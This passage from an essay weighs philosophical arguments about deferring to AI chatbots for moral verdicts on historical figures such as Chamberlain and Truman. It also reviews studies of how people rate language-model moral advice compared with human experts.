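He also distinguishes several kinds of deference. He sees little wrong with relying on someone's knowledge of the facts, such as whether an animal can suffer. It is more troubling to ask a priest to work out what our own values imply when honesty conflicts with honouring our parents, especially if we don't know which values the priest used. It is most troubling to adopt a new value on the priest's word alone. A reader who asks a chatbot about Chamberlain might be deferring in any of these ways. If the answer is just "Yes, he was wrong",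 she can't tell whether she has accepted a claim about what Chamberlain knew or a principle about what states owe their allies.

### What deferring costs

Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) is mainly about verdicts given without reasons. She accepts that people can gain knowledge from such verdicts, but thinks they usually can't gain understanding, because understanding is a set of abilities that people develop through practice. A reader who has only been told that Chamberlain was wrong can't work out whether Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister who also signed the Munich Agreement, was wrong too.

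Hills also thinks that acting on someone else's moral verdict makes the act less admirable. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

Hills still thinks people whose moral judgment is poor may do better to trust someone else's. In the same way, a temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one would do better not to start. Hills takes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. A reader who grew up on heroic stories about Jefferson might have a similar reason to trust other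 people's judgment of him over her own.

### The optimists' replies

Optimists about moral testimony think there is often nothing wrong with relying on it. Paulina Sliwa, who equates moral understanding with moral knowledge, describes a man called Sam who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. Sliwa thinks the call is disturbing because Sam didn't know something so obvious. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) uses arithmetic to illustrate a similar argument by Daniel Groll and Jason Decker. Someone who believes that two and two make four only because a friend said so also has a problem unrelated to morality. On this view, we should worry about a reader who needs a chatbot to tell her that slavery was wrong, but not about one who asks for a verdict on Munich.

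David Enoch argues that when people have to decide whether a war is just, the stakes may make getting the answer right more important than working it out for themselves.

Fileva finds some of these cases persuasive, but says they refute only the claim that deferring is always wrong. She defends a weaker claim, that people need a special reason to let someone else do their moral reasoning. Convenience is reason enough to let a friend calculate the tip in a restaurant, but not to let the friend decide whether a war is unjust. This seems right, and it fits how most of us would react to someone who said he had no time to think about Hiroshima and had just taken ChatGPT's view.

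She traces our unease to our commitment to governing ourselves morally as a community. She doesn't think a lack of understanding explains it, because we often trust our own moral intuitions without being able to explain them. If she is right, we have a further reason to worry about chatbots. Far fewer people would take part in the argument about Jefferson if millions took their opinion of him from the same few models.

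### Whether a conversation can pass on understanding

Most chatbots give reasons with their verdicts, so users don't have to take the verdicts on trust. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on understanding if the listener does some of the work. In deferential testimony, the listener's belief rests on the speaker's work, while in cooperative testimony, what she already thinks and knows plays a significant part in how she reaches her new view. If Sam's friend had explained that a child's life matters far more than any suit, Sam could have connected this with what he knew about drowning. He would then know what to do if the next person in the water were a short adult.

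Fileva replies that testimony can help listeners understand the reasons for a verdict, but once they do, they no longer believe the verdict because somebody told them. This dispute is partly about how to use the word "testimony", since both sides allow that a listener can come to understand the reasons.

Fileva also points out that a listener who understands wouldn't have to change her mind just because the speaker did. Chatbot users can treat this as a test of their own understanding, because developers often replace their models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If an update reversed a model's verdict on Truman, a reader who had merely adopted the old verdict would have no reason to keep it, while one who understood the argument for it could ask whether the new model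 had a better argument.

A reader can check a model's argument about Chamberlain and the facts behind it, regardless of how the model reached its verdict. But she has to actually check them, because if she skims the reasons and remembers only the verdict, she is still deferring to the model.

### Whether it matters when the person is dead

Much of the dispute over deference concerns choices that people still have to make, such as whether to eat meat. Extending it to judgments of the dead is an extrapolation, and there are arguments both for worrying less about deference in that case and for worrying more.

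The objection to moral deference seems weaker for historical figures because a reader who decides that Chamberlain was wrong usually doesn't have to act on that judgment. Hills's point about the shopkeeper, which is about action, then doesn't apply. Feelings may matter less too. Enoch suggests that deference bothers us because we expect moral judgment to involve appropriate emotions. Fileva answers that we don't object when someone calmly judges a calamity in a distant country to be bad, and the same could be said of a famine in 1840.

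But low stakes also weaken the best argument for deferring. Enoch's point was that some decisions are too important to get wrong. Nobody suffers if a reader takes another month to make up her mind about Chamberlain, so she has time to think it through herself. The stakes are higher when a verdict leads to action, for example when a city council votes on a statue or a government considers compensating the descendants of people it wronged.

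The worry seems stronger for students, because one purpose of studying history is to learn to judge. A student who copies a verdict on the Munich Agreement misses that practice, like a pupil who has a friend do her arithmetic homework. The student will also find it hard to tell whether politicians are being fair when they compare negotiations with Munich, having never worked out what was wrong with the agreement. A person who looks Chamberlain up while watching a film loses little.

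### How much weight a verdict deserves

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, on which people weigh an AI system's opinion together with everything else they know, instead of letting it replace their own reasons. One advantage, it argues, is that people keep using their own expertise and so are less likely to lose it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that Chamberlain acted wrongly, and that a model gives the right verdict in 80% of such cases, whether or not the person acted wrongly. If the model's verdict is that he did, the odds that he acted wrongly rise from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86%. This assumes that the verdict is new evidence. If it only repeats the books she has already read, raising her estimate would count them twice, so she should stay at 60%.

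The calculation also depends on the 80% figure, and nobody knows the true figure. Howell suggests testing a moral adviser on questions you can judge well, then trusting him on others if he does well. That works less well for language models, which may reproduce a good verdict on Jefferson but judge an obscure official badly, or change their verdict with the language of the question. When a model has no track record, readers are likely to go by how wise its answer sounds.

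### How people rate machine moral advice

People have rated models' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a companion study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

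GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave the model one example of Appiah's writing to imitate and didn't tell the raters who had written what. People found the two sources about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small group of academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, which is too close to 50% to mean much.

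In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful, so part of the rise from 27.4% may come from the change of question. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice. Knowing the source therefore lowered the share who found the model's advice more useful by about seven percentage points.

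*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined whether people can recognise a machine's moral reasoning. Qian works at Google DeepMind, which lists the study among its publications. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, while others involved dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Raters guessed who had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. In all, 230 people took part in the experiments.

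People guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with 50% by chance. Much of this was due to style, because the models wrote longer answers with fewer typos and seldom used the first person. When the researchers had another model shorten the older model's answers and add typos, people found them harder to detect but still did better than chance.

Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but people may also conclude that a machine wrote an argument because they dislike it. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues is better evidence of bias because the researchers controlled who saw the labels. Participants in the moral Turing test also tended to unknowingly prefer the machine's answers on the most personal dilemmas, such as the one on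 the bridge. This preference was clear only for the newer of the two models, both of which belong to the GPT-3.5 family and were long out of date when the study appeared.

### Why a high rating is weak evidence of being right

None of these studies had an independent way to tell which advice was correct, so a rating of "morally correct" shows only that the raters thought so. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about at length. He sees no reason to trust their average opinion over Appiah's. History also gives reason to doubt such ratings, since white readers in Charleston in 1850 would probably have rated an elegant defence of slavery above a clumsy attack on it.

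Good writing can also raise a rating without improving the advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 with ones by undergraduates, and the adults rated GPT-4's higher. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote the study with the three groups, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

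A high rating is evidence that a verdict is right only if right verdicts get high ratings more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model writes polished essays for both sides of questions with settled answers, and readers give high ratings to 80% of the essays on the right side and 75% of those on the wrong side. A high rating would then raise a verdict's chance of being right from 50% to only about 52%. Researchers could run this test on historical cases, and the results would be more informative than another comparison between a model and a newspaper columnist.

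Raters can also miss faults that appear only when someone compares several answers. PsyPost describes research in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and said "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. Someone who asks "Was Chamberlain wrong to sign?" might therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks "Was Chamberlain right to sign?", and each might find the answer wise. A user can check for this by asking both questions in separate conversations.

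### Three ways to use a model

Relying on the model's verdict on Chamberlain requires the most from the model. It has to get the facts right, estimate the risks without hindsight, choose a defensible standard, separate whether he acted wrongly from whether he is to blame, and weigh the considerations. If it fails at any of these, the reader may form a false belief without any sign of the error. Few readers need a chatbot for questions on which nearly all informed people agree, such as whether slavery was wrong, but its verdict on those is fairly safe to accept.

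Using a machine only to list considerations demands less of it, because the reader does the weighing. Current models can list most of the points that philosophers raise about present-day dilemmas, so this use seems promising. But they may leave out something important. A reader who never learns that the Czechoslovak government had no seat at Munich, for example, may weigh everything else carefully and still judge the agreement too kindly. She can reduce this risk by comparing lists from two models with a historian's account.

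The reader can also write down her own verdict and reasons, and then ask the model for the best case against them. This can help even if the model's own verdict would be wrong. She can reject a weak argument, so it does little harm, and a strong one gives her an objection she has to answer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar role, in which an AI adviser helps people reflect instead of ruling on the question. Terwiesch suggests asking for arguments in the style of particular thinkers. For Truman, a reader might ask for Anscombe's case and then for Stimson's.

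This use still requires true facts, and the models Ortu and colleagues tested were much less accurate when pushed toward a revisionist account. The reader should tell the model to argue only from facts that historians accept, and she should check any fact that changes her mind. A fluent case for the other side may still be wrong, so she can also ask the model to rebut it.

None of these experiments had students judge historical figures with a chatbot's help, so they can't show whether doing so improves students' judgment. The closest one, in which people talked to Talkie-1930, measured their opinion of the past, not how well they judged it. To test this, researchers could randomly assign students to receive a chatbot's verdict on Chamberlain, a list of considerations, or a case against their own view, with a fourth group working from books alone. A week later, all four groups would judge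 Daladier without a chatbot. If Hills is right, the students who received only a verdict should do worst.
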